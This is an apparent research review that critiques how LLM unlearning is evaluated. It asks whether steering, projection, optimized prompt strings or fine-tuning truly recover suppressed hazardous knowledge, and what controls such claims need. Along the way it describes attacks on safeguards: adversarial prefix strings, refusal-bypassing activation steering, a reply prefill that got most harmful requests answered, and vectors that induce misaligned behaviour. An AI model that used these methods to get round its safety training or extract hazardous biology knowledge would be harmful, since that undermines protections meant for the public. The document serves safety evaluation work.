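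A model can score above chance on WMDP without knowing the answers, because the options contain clues. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. The researchers also showed three language models the options without the questions and discarded every item the models could answer this way, which left 868 of the 1,273 questions.

A model that had never read anything hazardous could therefore score well above 25%. An unlearned model that scores 28% or 31% does worse than a test-taker who knows nothing about the subject and picks the longest option. Projection could raise the score by many points even if it restored only ordinary test-taking skill. The IDK-AP model's 42.1% and the 45.1% that Łucki and colleagues report for NPO are both below the 46% that option length alone would give. The RMU results, between 54% and 65%, are harder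 to explain this way, although a model might combine length with other clues.

*Deep Ignorance* also offers the nearest thing to a reference model that never learned the hazardous material. Its researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then searched for changes to the activations that would make the models answer a set of practice questions correctly. These changes also worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions, but they failed on a version of the test that evaluates each answer separately, so that the model never sees the options together. The researchers suspect that the changes had given the models general strategies for multiple-choice tests. A higher score after a change to the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model had hazardous knowledge to recover. Projection may not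 have this effect, because it can change the activations in far fewer ways than a search guided by correct answers.

Measured recovery can also depend on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored unlearned models to their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Łucki and colleagues compared letters, so rerunning their projection experiment with the full answer texts would show how much of the recovery remains.

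Some of the knowledge that returns may never have been in the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget documents for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model trained without those documents would still learn some of the answers from other sources. When unlearning lowers the score almost to 25%, it has probably also suppressed general knowledge, which projection may be restoring along with the targeted knowledge.

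A recovered score can also come from repairing a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had ruined. Fine-tuning it on forget-set material raised its hazardous-knowledge score by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy rose even more, from 26.3% to 54.5%. The August 2026 researcher found a similar pattern in the GradDiff model. Training it on school mathematics problems doubled its biology score to 54.1% and raised its general knowledge score from 24.9% to 54.7%. These experiments used fine-tuning, but general accuracy should be checked after projection too, and a stable general score is one reason to take the RMU results seriously.

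### The reasoning behind newly correct answers

The August 2026 researcher also had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their answers, to check whether the text supported the option they had picked. The table compares questions that the models got right only after the intervention with questions they got right both before and after it.

| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the answer | Right option, no support in the text | Contradictory or incoherent |
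|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers had reasoning that supported them. If 40% of the 25.9 points that the RMU model regained had such support, the supported gain would be about 10 points, or 23% of the lost score instead of 57%. This rough estimate is probably too low, because unlearning had also damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, so bad reasoning doesn't always mean that an answer was a guess. Even on questions the models still answered correctly after unlearning, the reasoning supported the answer only about 60% of the time, and 30% to 37% of the texts were contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7% for the original model.

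Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30, so each group may have had only 30 answers. With samples that small, the margin of error would be almost 20 points either way, and the difference between 40% and 63% could be partly chance.

The NPO model is a more extreme case. It regained 64% of its lost score, the highest share of the six models, but wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how this can happen. They also applied NPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it lowered the scores of all four answer letters to similar values, while tokens that form gibberish scored highest. RMU kept the overall pattern of scores closer to the original and mainly changed the order of the letters.

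When four answer letters have nearly equal scores, a small change from steering can decide which ranks first. A change unrelated to the question wouldn't favor right letters over wrong ones, so it couldn't raise accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4%. The NPO model must still have contained something that distinguished right options from wrong ones, whether knowledge of biology or clues in the options. But the model could not express any of this in generated text, so the higher score would be of very little use to someone seeking hazardous information.

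Fan and colleagues also asked models WMDP questions without answer options and had a separate model judge whether each response implied the correct answer. The original model succeeded on 70% of the questions, the RMU model on 16%, the IDK-AP model on 7% and the NPO model on 2%. They did not use projection, but running this test before and after projection would show how many answers a model can state without options in each case.

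## What hidden states show about where the knowledge sits

Researchers have also compared the hidden states of original and unlearned models without trying to recover answers. This avoids the scoring problems of multiple-choice tests and can show which layers unlearning has changed, but it is harder to tell whether a change in the activations means that a fact is gone.

### Early layers stay close, late layers part

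Xiang and colleagues made such a comparison before they tried steering. They gave the original and unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same questions about the forgotten authors, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' activations at every layer. The similarity stayed very high for the first two-thirds of the layers and then fell sharply. For Chinese questions, it also dropped slightly in the earlier layers.

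Xiang and colleagues also compared English questions with their translations inside a single model. In the original model, the two versions of a question had similar activations through the middle layers and diverged in the late ones. In the unlearned model, the similarity was almost the same as in the original until the late layers. They infer that unlearning leaves the concepts shared across languages largely intact and acts mostly where the model turns them into words. Another test shows that a model can hold a fact without expressing it, even before any unlearning. A model fine-tuned in English scored 11 out of 100 on German questions about the authors, and telling it to answer in English raised the score by 61 points.

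Xiang and colleagues caution that two activations can point in nearly the same direction even if the model isn't retrieving the same facts in both cases. Cosine similarities in transformers also tend to be high for any pair of inputs, and in the base model they were high even for unrelated questions. The researchers therefore rely on differences between the curves rather than their height.

The late divergence is also hard to interpret. At the end of a question, the last layers are preparing the next token. The original model is about to start an answer and the unlearned model is about to start a refusal, so their activations in these layers must differ whether or not the unlearned model still has the facts.

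One example suggests that a model that never learned the facts also differs from the original mostly in the later layers, though the example covers a single fact and uses a different kind of measurement. Lee and colleagues patched activations from a reference model never trained on the fact into a 16-layer Llama model. In the first layers, this barely changed the log-probability of the correct answer. The patch lowered it by 0.05 at layer 7, 0.84 at layer 11 and 1.71 at layer 15, the last.

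General similarity to a model that never learned the facts is also a poor guide to whether a model has learned them. Lee and colleagues tested CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares how two models arrange a whole set of activations. CKA distinguished models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't with an AUC of only 0.648, much worse than their own score.

### The unlearned model doesn't return to the base model

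Xiang and colleagues then used principal component analysis to plot the activations for the forget-set questions in two dimensions, along the directions in which the activations vary most. The activations came from three models: the base model before any training on TOFU, the original model and the unlearned model.

The unlearned model's points were clearly separate from the base model's, starting in the earliest layers. On Chinese questions, the original and unlearned models' points had also separated by layer 10, and there were three distinct clusters in the last layer. On English questions, the points for these two models often stayed in one broad cluster, although the two points for each question were some distance apart.

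Two dimensions can hide a lot, so the researchers also measured distances in the full space. At a given layer, the change that unlearning makes to the activation for question i can be written as

Δᵢ = g + εᵢ

where g is the average change over all questions and εᵢ is what is particular to question i. For most languages, the size of g stayed about the same from layer to layer, while the average size of Δᵢ grew towards the output. The question-specific part therefore grew. A single steering vector per layer can cancel only the common part, which may be one reason why steering didn't recover everything. Chinese was again an exception, with a much larger common shift between about layers 8 and 18.

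The unlearned model's activations were about as far from the base model's as the original model's were. Xiang and colleagues take this as support for suppression, because they expect successful unlearning to bring the activations back to the base model's. But even perfect unlearning would leave a large distance, since the base model had never seen any of the 200 authors and the unlearned model was supposed to keep what it knew about 198 of them. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on only those 198 authors. Without it, the distance from the base model is weak evidence about whether the unlearned model still holds knowledge of the other two.

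### Measuring whether differences point the same way

*The Geometry of Ignorance* proposes a test that needs only one model. The paper argues that if a model knows a subject, replacing the subject's names with neutral ones should shift the activations in much the same direction from question to question, whereas the shifts should point in different directions if it doesn't.

For each question i, the researchers join the question to its correct answer, run the text through the model, and average the activations over all tokens at one layer. They do the same with an anonymized version of the text and subtract the result to get a difference vector zᵢ. Anonymized steering uses similar differences one at a time, but the researchers here study how a whole set of them is arranged.

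One of their measures is an entropy:

S = −log₂ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ)² / (Σᵢ |zᵢ|²)² ]

It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and reaches log₂ n for n vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Long vectors count for more than short ones, though the researchers also tried a version that rescales them all to length one.

They also use a distance measure. They divide the questions into ten batches, average the difference vectors in each batch, rescale each average to length one, and take the mean squared distance between pairs of batches. For two such directions a and b, the squared distance is

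|a − b|² = 2 − 2(a · b)

This is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The table below uses invented examples with two vectors each, each standing for a separate batch.

| Invented case | Vectors | Entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Scattered | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 0 | 4 |

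Both measures are low for the aligned pair and higher for the scattered pair. They differ for the opposite pair because the entropy uses the square of each product, which removes its sign.

The researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors in ten models with 2 to 14 billion weights. None of these models had trained on TOFU. Entropy and distance were both lower for Harry Potter in all ten. In Llama 2 7B, for example, entropy was 3.81 for Harry Potter and 4.54 for TOFU, and distance was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for TOFU.

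The direction of the result is consistent, but its size varies widely. Cohen's d measures that size as the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. For the distance measure, d was 18.9 at the layer chosen because it separated the two sets best. It was 3.0 in nine models at a fixed depth, 80% of the way through the layers. In a check of different batch sizes on nine models, d was only 0.74 with the usual ten batches, which could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

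### One fictional world against many separate people

The two sets of questions differ in breadth as well as in whether the models know the answers. All the Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, whereas the researchers drew the TOFU questions at random from 4,000 questions about 200 authors. A random draw of 100 would cover about 80 authors on average.

The name substitutions could produce this result without any difference in knowledge. The anonymized Harry Potter questions repeat the same substitutions, such as "Alex Ryden" for Harry Potter and "Crystal Academy" for Hogwarts. Each repetition changes the same tokens in the same way, which should push the difference vectors in a common direction even in a model that knows nothing about the books. In the TOFU set, nearly every author has a different name and a different substitute, so the difference vectors would probably scatter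 even in a model that had learned all 200 authors perfectly.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Star Wars and with a second set of Harry Potter questions, and both differed from TOFU in the same way. But each of these also covers a single fictional world, so the repetition doesn't address the problem.

The ten models also knew the supposedly known facts less well than the comparison suggests, answering only 4% to 32% of the Harry Potter questions correctly. Gemma 2B had the lowest accuracy, but its difference vectors were the most closely aligned, with a distance of 0.22. Qwen2.5 14B had the highest accuracy and the second-largest distance, 1.12. Models from different families aren't strictly comparable, but if alignment measured how much a model knew, one would expect Qwen's vectors to be more closely aligned than Gemma's.

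A better test would keep the questions the same and change only the knowledge, for example by measuring a model on TOFU before and after training it on the facts about the authors. The researchers' unlearning experiments nearly do this in reverse. The next table gives the distance measure before and after unlearning by gradient ascent, after which the models' answers had no word overlap with the correct ones.

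| Subject | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.507 → 0.717 | 0.594 → 0.534 | 0.534 → 0.275 |
| Star Wars | 0.516 → 0.521 | 0.529 → 0.797 | 0.557 → 0.417 |
| Shakespeare | 0.379 → 0.598 | 0.416 → 0.750 | 0.395 → 0.284 |

If unlearning had removed knowledge and the measure tracked that removal, the distance should have risen. It rose in five cases and fell in four, including all three Qwen cases. Gradient ascent may have left the knowledge in place in some models, or the measure may respond to other kinds of damage. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each run, which makes the before and after figures harder to compare.

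### Scatter and recovery by steering

If scattered difference vectors indicate ignorance, steering should recover less knowledge from unlearned models whose vectors are more scattered. *The Geometry of Ignorance* tests this on the unlearned models its researchers had also steered. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the models' steering scores, where 1 means the two always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

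| Measure of scatter | Correlation with steering score |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the difference vectors | +0.48 |
| Distance between batch directions | 0.00 |
| Mismatch between the most active coordinates | −0.45 |

The last correlation comes from a second analysis with retrained models. That analysis measures whether different batches have their largest values in the same places, though the paper's main text and appendix define the measure differently. Only this correlation has the expected sign. Steering worked better on models whose vectors were more scattered according to the entropy measure.

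The researchers suggest that a more dispersed representation may give steering more directions to use. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the correlations and haven't tested it. The explanation also fits poorly with their starting idea that more scatter means less knowledge. The gradient ascent models may also have influenced these figures. They make up nine of the 44 unlearned models behind the entropy result, and all nine had steering scores at or below chance.

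No single layer reliably predicted recovery by steering after correction for the number of tests. The researchers tested 4,224 combinations of layer, measure and attack, with complete data for only 10 to 15 runs per attack. The best combination for steering had a correlation of 0.65 at layer 31, but with so many tests, some correlations of this size will occur by chance.

A simpler measure, similarity to the original model as measured by CKA, did about as well as the new measures. In the analysis with retrained models, it had a correlation of 0.43 with the steering score. Steering tended to recover more from models that unlearning had changed less. That pattern is plausible, but computing the similarity requires the original model and doesn't show where the knowledge sits.

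### Restoring parts of the original model

Swapping experiments reveal more than similarity measurements because researchers change one part of a computation and observe the effect on the output. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used them in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* to investigate which parts of a model are responsible for the effect of unlearning.

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Many interpretability researchers think that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of an MLP can be written as

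M = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The value vectors v₁ to vₙ are weights that stay the same for every input, and each makes certain tokens more or less likely. The coefficients m₁ to mₙ depend on the input and determine how strongly the model uses each value vector. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or the information that attention supplies.

Hong and colleagues made Llama 2 7B chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known subjects each, such as Harry Potter, Amazon Alexa and diabetes. They used DPO and a version of gradient ascent that penalizes changes to other outputs. The training texts came from the models' own pretraining data or a reproduction of it, so these were facts that the models had learned in the ordinary way. The researchers then restored one kind of component at a time from the original model, in five consecutive layers, and calculated

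recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the average squared difference from the original model's next-token scores over 30 tokens of output. For instance, if restoring a component reduces the error from 4 to 1, the recovery is 0.75.

Restoring attention in one layer can also change the coefficients in later layers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the other components held at their values from the unlearned model.

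| Restored from the original model | Others free to change | Others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (Llama 2) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | Above 0.9 | – |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge, mainly through the coefficients in the last few layers, and left the stored facts in place. This would also explain why, as training continued and the models' answers about the target subjects changed more, their answers to unrelated questions changed too.

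The near-zero result for value vectors doesn't by itself show that unlearning left them intact, because restoring a vector that the unlearned model no longer uses will do nothing, even if unlearning had damaged it. The coefficient result is better evidence, because with the original coefficients, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced almost the original output, so they must still have worked.

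However, the restored coefficients come from a run of the original model, which has already computed much of its answer by the last layers. The coefficients reflect this, so the experiment doesn't show that the unlearned model could have produced them itself. The auxiliary-author steering experiment is stronger in this respect because it gave the unlearned model no information specific to the missing answers. The recovery measure is also limited, since it compares scores for the whole vocabulary and doesn't test whether the model states the right fact.

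The answer also depends on what counts as a stored fact. A value vector that makes "Ron" more likely doesn't record whose friend Ron is. That link depends on the weights that compute the vector's coefficient, since they determine which inputs activate the vector. Hong and colleagues treat a change to these weights as a change in retrieval. Someone who considers the link itself to be the fact could call the same change partial removal.

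### Reading an unlearned model's activations with the original

Lee and colleagues swap whole activations instead of components, and in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. On their scale, 0 means a fact is intact, and 1 means knowledge of it has fallen to the level of a model that never learned it.

They compare this score with one from the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation straight into token scores, as if it came from the last layer. In a model trained with DPO to say that it doesn't know, the logit lens gave a score of 0.80 for the fact that an author wrote "historical fiction", meaning the fact was mostly erased, while swapping gave 0.21. Unlearning may have changed the activations into a form that the last layer's conversion could no longer decode but the layers in between could still process.

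The score at the last layer was only 0.25, and at that layer it reflects little more than the unlearned model's own prediction. The test supplies the correct answer up to the words that state the fact. With that text supplied, the model still assigned "historical fiction" a much higher probability than a model without the knowledge would. In this case, unlearning seems to have affected whether the model would begin the answer more than whether it could finish it.

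The methods varied widely. The table below gives the score for one version of each method, chosen for its results on other tests. The models had one billion weights and had unlearned 20 TOFU authors.

| Unlearning method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on "I don't know" answers | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| DPO with "I don't know" answers | 0.69 |
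| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.74 |
| AltPO, which rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL, which trains on the model's own adjusted predictions | 0.87 |

A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that hadn't, and only AltPO and UNDIAL exceeded it. Most other methods scored well between 0 and 1, which fits neither intact facts with blocked retrieval nor complete removal. However, a high score can also result from general damage, because the measure counts any disturbance beyond the level of the model that hadn't trained on the facts as complete erasure.

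Scores also varied by question type within a single model. In one model trained on "I don't know" answers, questions with yes-or-no answers scored 0.62 on average, while names, book titles and other details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training on it changes the model more deeply for yes-or-no questions. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no, and the overall score was 0.08.

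## What a recovered answer proves

Comparing hidden states can't settle whether an unlearned model is still able to produce a fact. A correct answer under steering is more direct evidence, but it takes an argument to get from that answer to the weights:

1. With steering, the unlearned model gives the fact.
2. The steering vector did not supply the fact.
3. The model did not guess it, and the researcher did not pick out a lucky run.
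4. The unlearned model's weights therefore still hold the fact.

To show that a recovered answer came from the model's weights, a study has to rule out the steering vector, the wording of the question and chance. Most steering studies control for some of these alternatives but not all.

Multiple-choice tests can even leave it unclear whether the model has given the fact. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues tested an attack that puts an optimized string of tokens before every WMDP biology question. The model then chose the right letter 53.9% of the time, but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. In the August 2026 project on Llama 3, fewer than half of the newly correct choices came with reasoning that supported them. Fan and colleagues warn that multiple-choice scores can also err in the other direction, often making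 unlearning look more successful than it is. It is safer to have the model write out the fact, and to ask for details that are hard to get right by chance, such as a date or a title.

### Vectors that contain the answer

Suppose a researcher builds a model-contrast vector from the same question that the unlearned model will have to answer. Let o be the original model's activation at the last token and u the unlearned model's. Steering with their difference gives

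h′ = u + α(o − u)

When α = 1, h′ equals o, so the unlearned model's later layers continue from the original model's activation, which may already contain the answer. A correct output might show only that those layers can turn that activation into words.

A vector can also supply something the model never learned. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a vector on the distances and compass directions between real cities and one identified only by a codename, such as "City 12345". They added the vector to Gemma 3 12B's activations at the codename's tokens and left the weights unchanged. The steered model could then identify the city and answer other questions about it. Gemma already knew about the real city, but the vector supplied the link to the codename. Someone who saw only the answers could wrongly conclude that the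 link was in the weights.

Using the same vector for every question doesn't fully rule this out. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a fixed vector to every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector's effect depended on whether the prompt contained the trigger, so a single vector can do more than push every answer the same way.

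Model-contrast vectors can carry behavior into a model that never had the relevant training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. When they added the difference to the original model's activations, it gave harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, which it had almost never done before. This is weaker evidence that the vectors can carry facts, because the original model may have been able to write those answers all along.

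The control is to build the vector from material that doesn't contain the answers, as Xiang and colleagues did with their auxiliary authors.

### Tests that add information

Feng and colleagues argue that a test says little about unlearning if the test itself puts new information into the model. Their main example is the optimized string. Łucki and colleagues had used strings of 100 tokens, optimized on fewer than ten questions, to raise an unlearned model's biology score to nearly 55%. Picking out one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

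1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string therefore has just enough room for the answers, but that doesn't show it contained them. A search based on fewer than ten questions was unlikely to pick up the answers to all the others.

Feng and colleagues ran a more persuasive experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on that model. The same string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model hadn't unlearned anything, so the gain can't have come from reversing unlearning. The string may have conveyed some answers or made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

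The objection to steering looks even stronger when the vector is measured in bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, and many experiments steer several layers. Whether the objection applies to a steering test therefore depends on where those numbers come from.

| Source of the vector or direction | What it could add | Escapes the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model, on real and anonymized prompts | Only what that model computes from the prompts | Yes |
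| Any source, used only for projection | Nothing directly, though the choice of directions could favor certain answers | Largely |
| Original and auxiliary models, on questions about other people | General patterns in the answers | Largely |
| Original and unlearned models, on the test questions | The answers themselves | No |
| Optimization against the correct answers | The answers, or skill at the test format | No |

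Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also improved significantly on held-out questions, although the researchers had expected that learning about some authors would not help with others. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that help a model guess. A vector from auxiliary authors might convey some of these patterns, so even this careful design needs a measure of how well a model would do if it had never learned the answers.

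Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. For steering, the budget should include information from the search for good settings. Choosing one of 320 settings by its score on the test adds at most log₂ 320 ≈ 8.3 bits. That is far less than the 80 bits needed to encode the answers to 40 four-choice questions, but it can still raise the score a lot.

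### Guesses and lucky settings

A model can answer some questions about a person correctly without knowing anything about that person. A name can suggest a nationality or a native language, as seems to have happened in the ROME experiment. A researcher can leave out such questions or measure how often a model that never learned the facts gets them right.

Luck becomes a problem when someone tries many settings and reports the best. Take a test of 40 four-choice questions and a model that knows none of the answers. On average it gets 10 right, or 25%. Now suppose that a researcher steers at each of 32 layers with 10 strengths, which makes 320 settings, and treat the results as independent. If p is the probability of at least k correct answers in one run, the probability that the best of the 320 runs reaches k is

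1 − (1 − p)³²⁰

| Correct answers out of 40 | Probability in one run | Probability for the best of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 (37.5%) | 5.4% | Almost 100% |
| At least 17 (42.5%) | 1.2% | 98% |
| At least 18 (45%) | 0.47% | 78% |
| At least 20 (50%) | 0.06% | 17% |
| At least 22 (55%) | 0.005% | 1.5% |

The median best score is 18 out of 40, or 45%. A researcher who reported only the best run would seem to have recovered a good deal of knowledge from a model that has none.

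Real settings aren't independent, because neighboring layers and similar strengths tend to give similar answers. If the 320 settings behaved like only 20 independent ones, the median best score would be 15 out of 40, still well above chance. A longer test brings the best score closer to chance than this correlation does. With all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the best score from 320 independent settings would average only about 28.5%.

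The usual control is to choose the settings on one set of questions and test them once on another. The ignorant model would then score about 25% again. Sampling more answers doesn't replace this step. Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers per question, which made each measurement precise but couldn't show whether the same settings would work on other questions.

Luck can't explain the largest published gains, such as those of Xiang and colleagues on open questions. But it could easily account for part of a smaller gain, and readers can't tell how much when a study reports only its best setting.

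### Steering a model that never learned the facts

The strongest control is to run the same procedure, including the vector, questions, scoring and search for the best setting, on a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten data. If the vector contains the answers, the reference model will give them too. It will also benefit from hints in the names, regularities in the benchmark and settings that happen to score well. Only the amount by which the unlearned model outscores the reference model is evidence of remaining knowledge.

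For a fair comparison, the reference model should also go through unlearning, because a vector that cancels a learned refusal would do little to a model that doesn't refuse. With TOFU, researchers could fine-tune a base model on 198 authors, train it to decline questions about the other two, which it never saw, and then steer it. The following scores are invented.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
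|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | – |
| Unlearned | 3 | 50 |
| Reference, after the same unlearning | 3 | 25 |

A reference model that lacks the knowledge scores 25 under the same steering, so only the 68 points above that score can be attributed to the knowledge. Steering recovered 25 of those points, or 37%. The usual calculation leaves out the reference model and counts 47 of the 90 lost points as recovered, or 52%. If the reference model had also scored 50, there would be no evidence of recovery.

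No published study of steering on unlearned models appears to have run this control. Lee and colleagues used a reference model for patching activations, not for steering. *Deep Ignorance* altered the activations of models that had never seen the hazardous text, but had no unlearned model from the same training to compare them with.

The reason usually given for omitting a control trained without the forget set is the compute it requires. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls such retraining infeasible for modern language models. That is a good reason when the facts come from pretraining, but with invented facts the control takes only one more round of fine-tuning and unlearning.

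Studies outside steering show how much our interpretation of a recovery can change when we compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten data. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, worked with image classifiers that had unlearned one class. They generated random inputs for the last layer, took those that the model classified with least confidence, relabeled them as the forgotten class and retrained only that layer. Many unlearned models could then recognize real pictures of the class again. But good general image features might make this possible even in a model that had never seen the class. When they ran the same procedure on such a model, they found that only some of the unlearning methods left more to recover than this baseline. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, make a similar comparison, using slightly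 altered examples that the unlearned model still recognizes but a model retrained without the forgotten data doesn't.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, trained small language models on invented facts and built reference models from the same training text with the forget set left out. They first tried a set of tests with fixed thresholds, which only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed. The reference model passed in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, so the thresholds were at fault.

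They also found that a single reference model isn't an exact standard. Repeating its training shifted the log-probability of some facts by about 0.93, a factor of 2.5 in probability. A steering study would therefore benefit from training several reference models and measuring how much their scores vary.

### Where access returns and where the fact sits

Showing that a fact is still in the weights doesn't show which layer stores it. Suppose adding a vector at layer 20 makes an unlearned model give an author's birthplace again. Perhaps layer 8 retrieves the birthplace, unlearning has made layer 20 block it, and the vector cancels the block. Or perhaps unlearning has weakened the model's representation of the author by layer 20, and once the vector restores it, layer 25 retrieves the birthplace. Steering works at layer 20 in both cases, but the fact is stored in the weights of a different layer.

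Research on editing facts has the same problem. Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores something by changing that part of the model and checking that the output changes as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) considers this test reasonable but incomplete, because a successful edit doesn't show that the change had to be in that place or that changing another place wouldn't have worked better. The paper finds that edits can succeed outside the layers where the usual methods locate a fact.

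The direction of a successful vector is also poor evidence of how the model represents a fact. For the codename tasks, Wang and colleagues compared their trained vectors with the difference between activations for the real name and for the codename. Both worked in early layers, but they pointed in very different directions. Vectors trained from different random starting points also had fairly low similarity to one another. A difference of means depends less on chance than a trained vector, because the prompts determine it completely, but it isn't necessarily the only direction that would work.

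Changing any one of several layers can also work about equally well. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to prefer risky or safe choices, changing one layer between about 20 and 30 was as effective as changing all of them. This makes it hard to argue that each of those layers separately contained the preference.

### When steering fails

A failed attempt can have many explanations. The researcher may have used the wrong layer, strength or direction, or unlearning may have changed each question's activation differently, so that no single vector can reverse all the changes. For example, anonymized steering failed on TOFU, but a model-contrast vector later succeeded on the same benchmark with other models.

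*The Geometry of Ignorance* doesn't treat resistance to steering after gradient ascent as proof that the knowledge was removed. It reports signs of suppression in its Llama 3 8B model, citing how little gradient ascent changed its measures of the model's hidden states. But the distance measure rose considerably for two of the three subjects, so the case for suppression in this model is also uncertain.

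Sometimes a test couldn't have found anything, whatever the model contained. Yang and Yeung check whether an unlearned model finds the forgotten facts less surprising than comparable facts it never learned, after subtracting how surprising each was to the base model. They rank m forgotten facts together with n never-learned ones. The strongest possible evidence is that all the forgotten facts come out as the least surprising, which has a probability of

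1 / C(m + n, m)

if the model treats both kinds alike. Here C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m facts from m + n. With four of each, the probability is 1/70, or 0.014. But the researchers were testing up to 20 models at a time, so to count a result as significant they required a probability below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. No model could fail the test, and none of the 820 did. When they used 16 never-learned facts instead of four, the smallest possible probability fell to 1/4,845, and the test found remaining knowledge in 498 of the same 820 models.

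Passing the better test didn't prove removal either. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level for the researchers to call them equivalent.

A failure to recover anything is stronger evidence that the facts are gone if the same procedure succeeds on models that certainly still hold them. Yang and Yeung built some such models. In one, they left the facts in place and subtracted 10 from the scores of the answer tokens, which makes those tokens about 22,000 times less likely relative to any other. In 12 of 45 cases, this model passed every test that didn't involve further training. A steering study could likewise hide facts in several known ways and report how many its vectors recover. If the vectors recover nearly all of the hidden facts but nothing from an unlearned model, removal becomes more plausible relative to the kinds of suppression tested.

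### What a chat user can reach

A user may be unable to get an answer by typing a prompt even if steering recovers it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and each one gives a single activation at a chosen layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and differences of mean activations. If someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

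The theorem only rules out a prompt that produces exactly the same state as steering. A prompt could still produce a similar state, or reach the same answer through a quite different one. Mishra and colleagues observed the second case when they showed a model examples of harmful requests followed by compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

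Experiments can test how often prompts and steering lead to the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues compared steering a model away from refusal with the simple trick of making its reply begin with the word "Here". The table shows how often two models complied with 572 harmful requests. The hardened version had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when something disturbs its activations.

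| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Hardened version | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

A text trick worked almost as well as steering on the ordinary model but failed completely on the hardened one, where steering succeeded. Mishra and colleagues judged compliance by searching the replies for set phrases, so the percentages are rough, but a difference of 91 points is far too large to be explained by that method.

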